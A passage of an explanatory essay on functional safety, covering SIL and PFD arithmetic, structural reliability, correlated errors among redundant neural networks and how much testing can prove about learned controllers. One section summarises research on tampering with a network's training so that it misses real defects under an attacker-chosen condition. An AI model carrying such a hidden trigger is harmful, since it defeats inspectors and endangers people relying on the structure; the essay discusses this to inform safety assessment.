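Engineers turn the required PFD into a safety integrity level (SIL). Companies can also assign a SIL without this calculation, and IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) illustrates several methods, some of them qualitative. The equipment supplier PR electronics gives these ranges, citing IEC 61511:

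| SIL | PFD, low-demand functions | Equivalent to failing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | Once in 10 to 100 demands |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | Once in 100 to 1,000 demands |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | Once in 1,000 to 10,000 demands |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | Once in 10,000 to 100,000 demands |

A low-demand function is one that the plant needs less than once a year. The reactor's trip qualifies, because the controller and the operator should both fail only about once in 100 years. Engineers measure functions that act more often by their rate of dangerous failures per hour.

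The reactor's required PFD of 0.02 falls within SIL 1. The trip must still achieve 0.02, because a trip with a PFD of 0.08 would also fall within SIL 1 but be four times too weak. In Chambers's example, considering all five causes together raises the requirement from SIL 1 to SIL 2.

Next, the engineer checks whether the proposed trip is good enough. Lundteigen and Rausand derive the usual formula as follows. Let hidden dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ. The chance that the trip has failed by a time t after its last test is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt as long as λt is small. It is zero just after a test and reaches about λτ just before the next one, where τ is the time between tests. The average is half of that:

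PFD ≈ λτ/2

With λ = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and a test every 8,760 hours (once a year), the PFD is about 0.009, which is below 0.02, so the trip passes. The expected frequency of runaways becomes about 9 × 10⁻⁷ per year. This PFD also means the trip is out of action without anybody knowing for an average of about 77 hours a year.

The formula assumes that each test finds every hidden failure, that the trip is as good as new afterwards, and that repairs take no significant time. The failure rate is also hard to check at a single plant. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that a component with this λ would pass about 56 yearly tests before one found a dangerous failure. An operator with 25 such components could expect to find a failure about every two years, so engineers usually need records from many components to estimate λ.

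A wrong assumption can change the result. With the shared sensor described above, the trip would need a PFD of 0.002 and would fail the check. Testing it every two months would lower its PFD to about 0.0015, but the company would then need a trip designed to SIL 2. If two more causes of overheating were as frequent as the control failure and had the same safeguards, the required PFD would be 0.0067, and the trip would also fail.

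An obvious remedy is to install two trips, either of which can shut off the feed. If they failed independently, their combined PFD would be (λτ)²/3, or about 0.0001, which is 86 times lower than a single trip's. In practice, a single cause can disable both. A technician may set both sensors wrongly, or the same dirt may clog both valves. Engineers allow for such common-cause failures by assuming that a fraction of dangerous failures affects every trip at once. If that fraction is 10%, the PFD of the pair is about 0.001, only nine times lower than a single trip's. Similarly, for three devices of which two must work, Lundteigen and Rausand find that common causes contribute about 87% of the PFD when the fraction is 10%.

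Maintenance can matter even more than the hardware. In another of their examples, hidden failures give a pair of devices a PFD of 0.000026. Repairs take a month, and if the company disconnects both devices during each repair while the plant keeps running, the PFD rises by about 0.0015, nearly 60 times the amount from hidden failures.

### The structural engineer's version

The steel frame that holds up the reactor needs a different calculation, because frames collapse too rarely for engineers to count failures as they do with relays. Structural engineers instead measure the strength of the material and the loads on it. They define a limit state, which Farahmand (2023), in *A System Engineering Approach to AI Security and Safety*, describes as a condition beyond which a structure is unfit for service. A floor passes a serviceability limit when it bends too much for the equipment on it, and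 a frame passes a strength limit when it can no longer carry its load.

For strength, the engineer writes

g = R − S

where R is the resistance, meaning the load the frame can bear, and S is the largest load it will meet in its working life. The frame fails if g is below zero. Steel varies from batch to batch and loads vary too, so both quantities have a spread. Suppose R has a mean of 500 kilonewtons and a standard deviation of 50, while S has a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 40. The average margin is 200. If R and S are independent, the standard deviation of the margin is √(50² + 40²), or about 64. Dividing one by the other gives the reliability index:

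β = 200 ÷ 64 ≈ 3.1

The average frame is thus 3.1 standard deviations from failure. If both quantities are normally distributed, the probability of failure over the frame's life is about 9 × 10⁻⁴.

The weak point of this calculation is the extrapolation. Nobody has tested enough frames to observe one failure in a thousand, so the result depends on the assumed shape of the distributions far from their averages. It also depends heavily on their spread. If the standard deviation of the load were 60 instead of 40, the probability of failure would be about 0.005, almost six times higher, even though the average frame would have the same margin.

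Structural engineers set a target for β much as process engineers set one for runaways. Farahmand calls this attitude to safety "good-enough". Engineers accept a small probability of failure when reducing it further isn't worth the cost, whereas researchers in computer security have often tried to build perfectly safe systems.

### Why software gets rules instead of a failure rate

The trip's PFD of 0.009 covers only random hardware failures. The trip also contains a program, and if somebody typed the temperature limit as 190 °C instead of 160 °C, the trip would act too late every time. IEC 61511 notes that a system's dependability against such systematic failures "cannot usually be quantified".

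Engineers would need to know which mistakes remain in the program to estimate how often conditions in the plant would trigger them, and they would correct any mistakes they knew about. Counting failures in service doesn't help much either, because a good safety program should almost never fail and each correction creates a slightly different program with little history of its own. Adding a second copy of the program doesn't protect against these mistakes, since both copies contain them.

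So the standards regulate how people develop the software. Engineers specify what the program must do, design and write it, and then test each stage against the matching part of the specification. The National Academies call this the V-model, which is meant to catch mistakes early, when they are cheapest to fix. Bloomfield and Rushby divide the checking into three tasks. Engineers must show that the specification meets the safety requirements, that the program meets the specification, and that any extra code does no harm. Extra code is common because a programmer who needs one function often installs a whole library.

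IEC 61511 also describes restricted programming languages in which engineers connect ready-made blocks, so that people who know the plant but aren't programmers can read the program. Before the hazard is present, an assessment team must confirm that the company has built and checked the safety system as planned. At least one senior member of the team must come from outside the design project. A higher SIL generally means more rigorous testing and tighter limits on the design.

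A SIL is therefore a range of probabilities that engineers can calculate for hardware, but for software it is a level of care in development, which people expect to produce fewer mistakes. For example, the reactor trip's PFD of 0.009 lies in the SIL 2 range, but the company could not call it a SIL 2 trip unless it had also developed the program to SIL 2 rules. Nobody can calculate how many mistakes those rules prevent, so the link between careful development and a particular PFD rests on engineering judgement.

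### Are the numbers falsely precise?

The product of several rough guesses can be mistaken for a measurement. The reactor's result of 10⁻⁴ runaways per year comes from three round numbers. The trip would need to be SIL 3 if the true values were all three times higher, and would hardly be needed if they were all three times lower. All three numbers are unlikely to be wrong by that much in the same direction, but even a single error of this size could raise the requirement from SIL 1 to SIL 2.

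Real studies disagree by much more than that. British authorities asked fuel storage companies to assess their overfill protection after an overfilled petrol tank exploded at Buncefield in December 2005. In the 15 studies that Chambers and colleagues collected, the total estimated frequency of events that could start an overfill ranged from about 0.0002 to 12 per year, a factor of 50,000. The sites had different tanks and different numbers of deliveries, but these differences can hardly account for such a range. Several analysts had split one human error into steps and multiplied the probabilities as if the steps were independent, which can make almost any mistake look impossible. Others used the customary failure probability of 0.1 for an alarm or an operator without evidence from the site, or counted low staffing twice as a reason why few people would die. Many didn't show that their safeguards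 were independent. Only one of the 15 studies tested how far its conclusion depended on an uncertain input.

Chambers and colleagues asked for better data, better training and routine sensitivity analysis, in which analysts vary the inputs and see whether the decision changes. They did not conclude that companies should give up the method. Its defenders can point out that each SIL spans a factor of ten, so small errors often make no difference, and that the calculation shows which cause or safeguard matters most even when the total is uncertain. The limits on what engineers may claim for ordinary controls and alarms also prevent some of the most optimistic guesses.

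Operating experience can also correct the numbers. The IEC requires plant operators to compare the failures they find, and how often the trip has to act, with what the designers assumed. If the reactor's trip acted twice in its first year instead of once in a century, the company would know long before anybody was hurt that its analysis was wrong. This check works well for starting events, which are fairly frequent, but less well for the accident itself, because no plant will run long enough to confirm a rate of 10⁻⁶ per year.

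The safety record of conventional engineering is another argument for its methods. According to the National Academies, the fatality risk on commercial jets in 2022 was 0.11 per million flights, so a person who flew every day would fly for about 25,000 years on average before a fatal accident. But airlines also investigate accidents, train pilots and replace parts early, so we can't tell from the record how much of the safety is due to the calculations.

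The fuel storage studies offer more direct evidence. Despite their very different inputs, 11 of the 15 recommended a new or replacement protection system with a SIL rating, which Chambers and colleagues thought sensible given the uncertain data. The errors may not have mattered much for those sites. Three other studies found that the existing equipment met the target. One of these had estimated the total frequency of starting events at about 0.0002 per year, the lowest of the 15.

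## Which assumptions of these methods does a learned component break?

The reactor calculations assumed that engineers knew what each part was supposed to do and how it could fail, that its behaviour stayed the same from year to year, and that nobody was trying to break it. These assumptions hold fairly well for relays and valves. If the company replaces the PID controller with a neural network, some of them fail outright and others only weaken. A few were already doubtful for ordinary software.

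### Somebody specified the behaviour in advance

An engineer checks the trip's program against a requirement such as "close the feed valve above 160 °C". Nobody wrote a comparable requirement for each situation the network may meet. The National Academies treat the training data as the network's specification, but an incomplete one, because no company can collect data for every combination of inputs. Where data is missing, engineers have to assume that the network's output changes smoothly. If it has learned to open the valve to 0.4 at one temperature and 0.6 at another, it should choose a value between those for temperatures in between. A PID rule does this by construction, but some learning algorithms don't do it reliably.

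Many of the usual checks need a specification. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) assessed whether the software methods recommended in ISO 26262, the car industry's version of IEC 61508, apply to machine learning. About half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods did not apply when there was no specification. When there was a specification but nobody could interpret the program, three quarters of the verification methods did not apply, but almost all of the testing methods still did.

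A company could therefore recover many tests by writing down some requirements for the network, for instance that the cooling valve must be fully open whenever the tank is above 150 °C. Such requirements are easier to write for controllers that work with temperatures and pressures than for networks that read camera images, because, as the National Academies point out, it is unclear how anyone would define the presence of a car in a picture.

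### Engineers can analyse each part separately

A conventional control program might have one routine for starting the reactor and another for normal running. If the start-up routine cools too slowly, a programmer can correct it without changing the other. A network uses the same weights for both. Retraining it to cool faster at start-up may also change what it does in normal running, so the company would have to test both again.

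The network's errors can also be correlated with those of other parts. Suppose the company adds a second network that recognises when the plant has left its operating domain, the range of conditions for which there is evidence, and hands control back to the PID rule. The National Academies warn that such a detector makes its own errors if it relies on machine learning. Those errors would probably occur in unfamiliar conditions, when the controller is also most likely to go wrong. An engineer who multiplied the two error rates would therefore get much too low a figure for the chance of both going wrong at once.

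### Engineers can list the ways a part fails

The list of failures for the shutdown valve was short, such as closing without a command or sticking open. The learned controller also has only a few kinds of wrong output. It can open the cooling valve too little, too much or too late, or keep swinging between extremes. Analysts will find all of these with the HAZOP guide words.

Engineers can't list the conditions that cause a learned component's errors. In an example from the National Academies, a network that told bears from dogs used snow in the background as evidence for a bear. Few people would have listed snow as a failure mode. A reactor controller might similarly rely on some vibration that happened to accompany high temperatures in the training data. The resulting error would also be hard to notice, because a wrong valve opening of 0.43 looks just like a correct one, whereas a broken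 sensor wire gives a reading outside the possible range.

A learned controller with fixed weights is hard to test because nobody can work out its output for a new input without running the network. *Safe AI* (2022) attributes the difficulty of testing AI systems to non-determinism, but such a controller normally gives the same output for the same input. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) concludes that AI has to be statistically predictable, whereas the standards rely on careful development to reduce software's systematic errors to an acceptable level. But a statistical prediction holds only while the plant resembles the conditions in which the statistics were gathered.

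### Tests can cover the important cases

Programmers measure how thoroughly they have tested conventional software by recording which parts of the code the tests have run. If the trip's program has one branch for temperatures above the limit and one for temperatures below it, two tests can run both. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) notes that AI systems lack a meaningful measure of this kind. A typical network does the same multiplications and additions for every input, so a single test would run every line of its code but show almost nothing about how it handles other inputs.

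The alternative is to cover the inputs. A controller with two temperature inputs, each divided into 100 steps, needs 10,000 tests. With eight such inputs it needs 10¹⁶, which would take more than 300,000 years at a thousand tests per second. Testers therefore have to choose a sample and use statistics to work out how much it can prove. The National Academies suggest dividing the operating domain into scenarios, such as a cold restart or a partly blocked cooling pipe, and measuring the error rate in each one. Separate error rates would show poor performance in a restart even if the controller did well in normal running, but only if the testers had included restarts among the scenarios.

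Testers assess whether a network can detect unfamiliar conditions by showing it examples they kept out of its training. The result is valid only if those examples resemble the unfamiliar conditions it will meet in operation, which the National Academies say nobody can check before deployment.

### Behaviour stays fixed

A relay's failure rate this year is a fair guide to next year's, but a neural network's error rate can change even if its weights don't. This happened to the power-station networks that worked in January and had failed by April.

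A learned component's overall error rate can rise simply because familiar situations occur in different proportions. Learning algorithms tend to reduce errors in common cases even when this increases errors in rare ones. Suppose the reactor's controller errs 0.1% of the time in normal running and 5% of the time during restarts. If restarts take up 1% of operating time, the overall error rate is about 0.15%. If a change in production raises that share to 10%, the error rate becomes 0.59%, about four times higher, although the network and the restarts are the same.

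Retraining can correct this, and the National Academies consider regular retraining necessary for any system that will keep encountering new conditions. But each retraining produces a different component, and the evidence for the old one may not apply to it. The company has to choose between keeping a controller whose evidence is going out of date and switching to a new one with little evidence.

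The assumptions so far correspond closely to five problems that ISO/IEC list for the verification and validation of AI: no specification in advance, behaviour that cannot be separated, limited test coverage, unpredictability, and drift. Redundancy and malicious inputs are not on that list, though ISO/IEC discuss both elsewhere in the report. Both topics deserve equal weight here, because the low accident frequencies in conventional calculations depend on the assumption that safeguards fail independently of one another and only by accident.

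### Redundant channels fail independently

Suppose the company also wants a learned trip and buys two networks from different suppliers, and either network can shut off the feed. The company would like to multiply their failure probabilities. Engineers once hoped to do the same for conventional software and proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a program to the same specification and the system compares the results.

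Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave students at two American universities the specification of a small missile-defence program and told them not to discuss it with each other. The 27 resulting programs each had to pass 200 random tests, and were then all run on the same million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded more than 99.9% of the time. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs. This happened on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once.

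The effect on a particular pair could be much larger. One program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from California failed 936 times, so chance would have produced about two shared failures, but there were 325. Using both programs would still have reduced failures, but only to about a third of the better program's total.

Some of the shared mistakes were gaps in reasoning. The program had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line, and more than one student checked for an angle of 0° but forgot 180°. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder, so people working separately still make mistakes in the same places. They didn't conclude that N-version programming was useless, and they acknowledged that they had tested only one problem with short programs. Supporters of the technique attacked the study anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight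 & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it.

Networks may have even more in common than those programs did. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that similar algorithms trained on the same data tend to have highly correlated errors. Models often share training data. For example, the ten AI weather models in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) all learned mainly from ERA5, a single reconstruction of past weather. A grid operator who bought forecasts from two of their makers would still depend on one dataset.

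*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) measured shared errors among networks that find objects in simulated driving scenes. One network was wrong on about 19% of detections. If a second, equally accurate network had failed independently of the first, both would have been wrong on about 3.8%. Instead, two networks of different designs were both wrong on 9.6%, and five were all wrong on 4.4%, compared with about 0.03% if their failures had been independent. Different designs still helped, since the two networks in one of the more varied pairs were both wrong on 7.1% of detections, compared with 15.6% for two versions of the same design.

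Separate training data may not solve the problem either. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help...*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) trained small image-classification networks with different data, designs and starting weights. Even the most diverse networks had an error correlation of nearly 0.60, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means they err on exactly the same inputs. The researchers could force the correlation down to zero during training, but the individual networks then performed worse. Giving each network data from a different simulated sensor worked better, but the errors were still far from independent.

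The supplier's name is also a poor guide to whether two models fail independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of questions, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. More accurate models chose the same wrong answer more often. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, did so in 99.87% of the cases where both were wrong. An alarm triggered by differing answers would have missed almost all of those errors.

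*FailBench* (2026) found weaker overlap. Its 13 detectors of robot failures mostly erred on different samples. On average across pairs, both detectors were wrong on 28% of the samples that at least one got wrong. Whether this exceeds chance depends on the error rates. Two independent detectors would overlap by about 14% if each were wrong a quarter of the time, and by 28% if each were wrong 44% of the time. Either way, combining the best three detectors raised the score only from 0.76 to 0.78.

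### What shared errors do to the calculation

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the chance that two models err together. If both have the same error probability p and their errors have a correlation ρ, it becomes

probability that both fail = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

The first term is what an engineer would get by multiplying, and the second is the addition for shared errors. Suppose each of the reactor's two learned trips fails on 1 demand in 100:

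| Correlation | PFD of the pair | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | Same |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 2 times higher |
| 0.1 | 0.0011 | 11 times higher |
| 0.26 | 0.0027 | 27 times higher |
| 0.6 | 0.0060 | 60 times higher |

A correlation of 0.01 between the two networks' failures doubles the PFD. At 0.6, adding the second trip cuts the PFD by less than half. When p is small, the pair's PFD is close to ρ × p, so cutting p tenfold for both networks improves the pair by a factor of about ten instead of a hundred.

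The 0.26 in the table is the average correlation that Gorbett and colleagues measured between language models from different families when judging whether statements were true. Within a family it was 0.36. They considered the difference unimportant because using different families reduced the share of false statements that both models accepted only from 9.8% to 8.9%. That is reasonable for models that are wrong about one time in five, because correlation then accounts for only about half of the joint errors. But for trips that fail once in 100 demands, a correlation of 0.26 accounts for 96% of the joint failures, so diversity matters much more.

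None of these studies tested plant controllers, and the correlation might be lower among networks that rarely fail. But a company that wants to claim that its networks fail independently would have to measure the correlation, which would be slow because very reliable networks rarely fail together. A learned controller is better paired with a conventional trip that has its own temperature sensor than with another network, because the trip shares neither the controller's training data nor its method.

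### Nobody causes the failure on purpose

A random failure rate describes failures that occur regardless of what else is happening in the plant. The reactor's conventional trip is out of action, without anybody knowing, for about 77 hours a year, and a runaway is unlikely to begin in those hours. But an attacker who controls both the trip and the cooling can disable the trip before interfering with the cooling, which makes the trip's PFD for that event 1 instead of 0.009.

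If the attacker also falsifies the operator's display, only the mechanical relief valve is left, with its failure probability of 0.01. About one such attack in 100 would burst the tank, compared with about one control failure in 110,000. Engineers can't use failure records to estimate how often attacks would burst the tank, because the number of attacks per year depends on people's motives, skills and opportunities. That number can also change suddenly if somebody discovers a weakness in equipment that many plants use.

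Conventional safety systems already face this problem. In 2017, attackers put malicious software now known as Triton into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The plant shut down safely and nobody was hurt. According to FireEye, a security company that investigated, the shutdown began when redundant processors in the controllers failed a check against each other. Redundancy exposed the intrusion here, but processors that all ran the same altered program without a fault would have passed the check. HSE, Britain's safety regulator, now treats the security of industrial control systems as part of a plant's overall safety (*Cyber security*).

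Learned components also let attackers change a system's behaviour by tampering with the training, without altering any program code. In *SHM*, the French research institute CEA-List describes its experiment on AI that monitors structures such as bridges and rails. The researchers trained a network to locate defects in a metal plate from sensor signals, and tampered with the training so that the network would go wrong under a condition they had chosen. The network otherwise worked normally. Under the chosen condition, the attack succeeded in more than 80% of physical trials, and the network could miss a real defect.

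An inspector who tested that network on ordinary plates would have correctly measured a low error rate, but that rate would have been useless for predicting what happened under the attacker's condition. Several companies could also be using the same tampered model. Thapa and colleagues point out that a compromised supplier of data, models or updates can expose otherwise independent organisations to a common failure.

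### Is any of this new?

A sceptical engineer could object that ordinary software also fails systematically, and bad specifications caused accidents long before machine learning. HSE's collection of control system incidents supports this, as inadequate specification was the leading cause. According to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, about three fifths of the failures were present before the system went into operation. The incidents are old, but HSE maintains their lessons are still valid.

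O'Reilly's *Chapter 33. Control*, an extract from the book *What Went Wrong?*, gives the example of a site that used its water supply for firefighting and had a low-pressure alarm to prompt a switch to another source. Someone shut off the supply by mistake, but the water trapped in the pipe stayed under pressure, so the alarm never sounded. The alarm worked as specified, but the site needed to know whether water was available, which the pressure alone did not show.

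A system's environment can also make assurance harder than its learned component does. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) argues that much of the difficulty in assuring automated vehicles comes from open roads, where designers can't foresee everything that will happen, and that this difficulty would affect automated vehicles in general. A chemical plant is a more closed environment, so a learned controller there may be easier to assure than one that drives a car.

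The objection is largely right about shared failures and attacks, which occurred without any AI in Knight and Leveson's programs and in Triton. It is weaker on specification and review. An engineer could have spotted the water alarm's flaw in advance by reading its specification. Once the flaw was known, an engineer could describe it in a sentence and correct it by measuring flow as well. If a network's assessment of the water supply is wrong, there may be no faulty sentence to find. Developers can retrain the network on more examples, but they can't inspect its weights to confirm that the mistake has gone or that no new one has appeared.

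The error rates differ too. The worst of the 27 student programs failed on about 1% of its inputs, whereas the driving network was wrong on 19% of detections. The tasks were very different, but the comparison is still fair because nobody can write a conventional program that recognises cars as well as a network does. Companies often choose machine learning because a task is too hard to specify, so its most attractive uses are also likely to be among the hardest to assure.

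### Analysing harm when no part is broken

The English reactor accident, the explosion at Moerdijk and the silent water alarm all involved equipment that worked as designed. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method of hazard analysis that Leveson developed, is the main engineering response to such cases. It treats an accident as a failure to control the plant adequately, whether or not something broke, and has four steps:

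1. The team states which losses it wants to prevent and which hazards could lead to them, such as a tank that is too hot.
2. It draws the control structure, showing who or what commands each part of the plant and what feedback comes back. This includes operators and managers as well as computers.
3. For each command, it asks whether a hazard could result if the command is missing, if somebody or something gives it at the wrong moment or in the wrong order, if it is the wrong command for the situation, or if it lasts too long or stops too soon.
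4. It looks for reasons why this might happen, such as missing feedback, a delay or a mistaken picture of the plant.

For the English reactor, one command would be "increase the cooling water". At the third step, the team would find that giving this command too late after adding catalyst is dangerous, and would write a requirement that the cooling must increase in time, even during an alarm. The team wouldn't need to imagine a broken part, as it would in failure modes and effects analysis.

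This is useful for learned components because the third step concerns commands and their effects on the plant, not the controller's inner workings. The resulting requirements partly replace the missing specification. Testers can check the network against them, and engineers can build a conventional device that enforces them. The control structure also shows routes to harm outside the network, such as an operator who accepts the network's advice without time to check it, or a manager who approves a retrained version on old evidence. The team can also consider deliberately false signals at the fourth step.

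That step is harder with a network. If a PID controller might cool too late, an engineer can trace the reason to its target, its constants or its sensor. What a network has learned about the plant is spread over its weights, so the team can list general causes, such as training data without restarts, but can't tell whether it has found them all. STPA also relies on the team's knowledge and imagination, as HAZOP does, and doesn't produce a failure probability for the reactor's calculation. The company could use STPA to establish that the network must never keep the cooling low just after catalyst enters the tank. But it needs tests or proofs to find out whether the network will meet that requirement, or a separate safeguard to protect the reactor if it doesn't.

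## How much can testing and operating experience prove?

Engineers can test a component without understanding how it works by putting it in a series of situations, judging each response and counting the failures. This suits neural networks, because inspecting their weights reveals little about how they work. The failure count can support a numerical claim about reliability, of the kind used in the reactor calculation. The number of tests required rises steeply as the claim gets stricter.

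### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose the company builds a learned trip and wants to show that its PFD is below some value p. The trip passes n staged emergencies in a row. If its PFD were exactly p, it would pass each test with probability 1 − p and all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually want enough tests to bring the chance of such a lucky run down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

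Statisticians call this 95% confidence, meaning that a trip with a PFD of p or worse would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. The chance that the trip is good enough is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what the company knew about the trip beforehand.

Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, give the figures for the weakest performance that each SIL allows:

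| SIL | PFD below | Tests without failure (95%) | Tests without failure (99%) | Failures per hour below, for continuous functions | Hours without failure (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 30 | 46 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 (34 years) |
| 2 | 0.01 | 300 | 460 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million (340 years) |
| 3 | 0.001 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million (3,400 years) |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million (34,000 years) |

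The reactor needs a trip with a PFD of 0.02, and supporting the claim that it has one takes 149 tests without a failure. The company would have to stage emergencies for these tests, because the plant needs its trip only about once a century and 149 real demands would take about 15,000 years. If the trip failed once, the company would need 236 tests in all to support the same claim.

A trip that only just meets its target will almost certainly fail such a test. With a true PFD of 0.005, twice as good as SIL 2 requires, it would have a 22% chance of getting through 299 tests without a failure. With a true PFD of 0.001, the chance is 74%. A company that wants to pass therefore needs a trip several times more reliable than it claims.

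IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing of this kind for validating SIL 4 software, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. But Ladkin and Littlewood know of very few cases in which anyone has used it to show an assessor that safety software meets its numerical target.

### Targets that testing cannot reach

For the most critical aircraft systems, the usual target is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. By the same formula, demonstrating this would take about 3 × 10⁹ hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years.

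*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) gives the example of a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about 10¹⁰ hours on average before it failed. Even if 10,000 copies were tested at once, the first failure would take about 114 years to appear.

They also asked whether developers could test a program, fix each bug and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, the probability that a program would fail on a given input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

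Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and that engineers can test quickly. If a program handled one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected test time would fall to 1.3 years. They thought this exception was of little use for flight controls, which handle ten or more inputs per second. It is more promising for an emergency trip, although a realistic test has to reproduce minutes of rising temperature, not just a single reading.

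Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by another route. They asked what an observer with no other information should expect after a program has run for t₀ hours without failing. Under their assumptions, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure, and only about a 1% chance of running another 100,000. Fixing bugs improves reliability less and less, because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

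Other writers later credited Littlewood and Strigini with setting a fixed limit on the reliability that can be demonstrated, such as a PFD of 10⁻⁴. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), they replied that they had never proposed one, and that the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence it is practical to collect. Their 1993 arguments are decisive against trying to demonstrate that a learned component fails less than once in a billion hours, but they don't prevent anyone from testing a trip against a target PFD of 0.02.

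### Starting from earlier evidence

A company usually knows something about a system's reliability before testing it, for example from reviewing the design or building similar equipment. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with test results, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate. Nobody can justify a prior in that much detail, and when tests produce no failures, the result depends heavily on those details.

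Conservative Bayesian inference requires less from the assessor, who states only what the evidence supports, such as "I am 90% confident that the PFD is at most 0.001". Many prior distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result. For tests without failures, that prior allows only two PFD values, one exactly 0.001 and the other just above the value that the company wants to rule out.

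An assessor with that 90% prior confidence needs 83 failure-free tests to reach 95% confidence that the learned trip's PFD is below 0.01, compared with 299 by the ordinary formula. With a prior confidence of 10%, the assessor needs 569. Zhao and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that, with this method, no amount of testing can support a claim stricter than the one in the prior, here 0.001.

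For conventional software, Bloomfield and Rushby write that if careful development has made an assessor 95% confident that a system contains no dangerous faults, n hours without failure justify expecting about 10n more. But that confidence comes from understanding the design, so they doubt that assessors can justify it for systems based on machine learning. A company that asserted 90% confidence in its network without evidence would need 216 fewer tests, despite having learned nothing about the network. Zhao and colleagues suggest a better source of prior confidence, a simple conventional safety channel that sits behind the learned part and that engineers can verify in the usual way.

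### What mileage and running hours can show

Driverless cars show how the severity of an accident determines what operating experience can prove. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. Zhao and colleagues report a calculation by the research organisation RAND that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe as human drivers. With conservative Bayesian inference, the figure is 69 million miles for an assessor who is already 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than people, and 476 million for one who is only 10% confident.

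The required mileage grows quickly once people have died. RAND estimated that it would take about 5 billion miles to show a fatality rate 20% lower than that of human drivers, and a fleet with that lower rate would have about 43 fatalities over that distance. For the same number of fatalities, the conservative method requires 79 billion miles, even with the optimistic prior.

Less serious crashes are more frequent, so a fleet can establish their rate much sooner. If human drivers had a certain kind of minor crash once per million miles, 3 million miles without one would be enough. But a low rate of minor crashes doesn't prove a low rate of deaths. Even if the two rates may be correlated among human drivers, a driving system trained by machine learning could avoid nearly every scrape in a car park and still fail to recognise an overturned lorry on a motorway.

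The ENEOS record is also too short to show that its controller has no more than 0.1 dangerous failures per year, the rate the reactor calculation assumed for an ordinary controller. If four years without model-related problems mean that the ENEOS controller had no dangerous failures, they support a claim of fewer than about 0.75 per year. Supporting a claim of 0.1 would take 30 years without a dangerous failure at one plant, or one year at 30 similar plants.

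Operating experience accumulates faster when many copies of a system are in use, but the copies run the same software. Littlewood and Strigini mention that telephone switches in the American Bell system reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime per year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

### A precedent from crack inspection

Engineers use this arithmetic to qualify methods that look for cracks in metal without damaging it, for example with ultrasound. A common criterion requires 95% confidence that the method finds at least 90% of cracks of a given size. A method that finds 29 cracks out of 29 meets it, because a method that finds only 90% of cracks would have a 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7%, chance of finding all 29. A method that misses one crack must find 45 out of 46.

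The trial doesn't require knowing how the inspector recognises a crack, so a company can run it on a neural network that reads ultrasound signals. The trial must also include uncracked metal, because a network that reported a crack everywhere would score 29 out of 29.

Other parts of the precedent apply less well to networks. A larger crack usually gives a stronger echo, so engineers can often assume that a method that finds 2-millimetre cracks will also find 4-millimetre ones. But a network trained on few large cracks may miss them, so each size needs its own trial. Repeating an inspection helps if a tired inspector overlooked something, but a network given the same signal will miss the same crack again. Testing 29 ordinary plates would also not expose deliberate tampering like that in CEA-List's experiment.

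The claim is also modest. A detector that misses one crack in ten may be acceptable if inspectors return several times before a crack becomes dangerous, but missing even one crack in the reactor's relief valve could matter.

### The conditions behind every figure

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, hold that random testing and similar methods give very low confidence in learned components. For a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.02, the arithmetic alone does not support such a broad view, but considering its assumptions makes their pessimism easier to defend.

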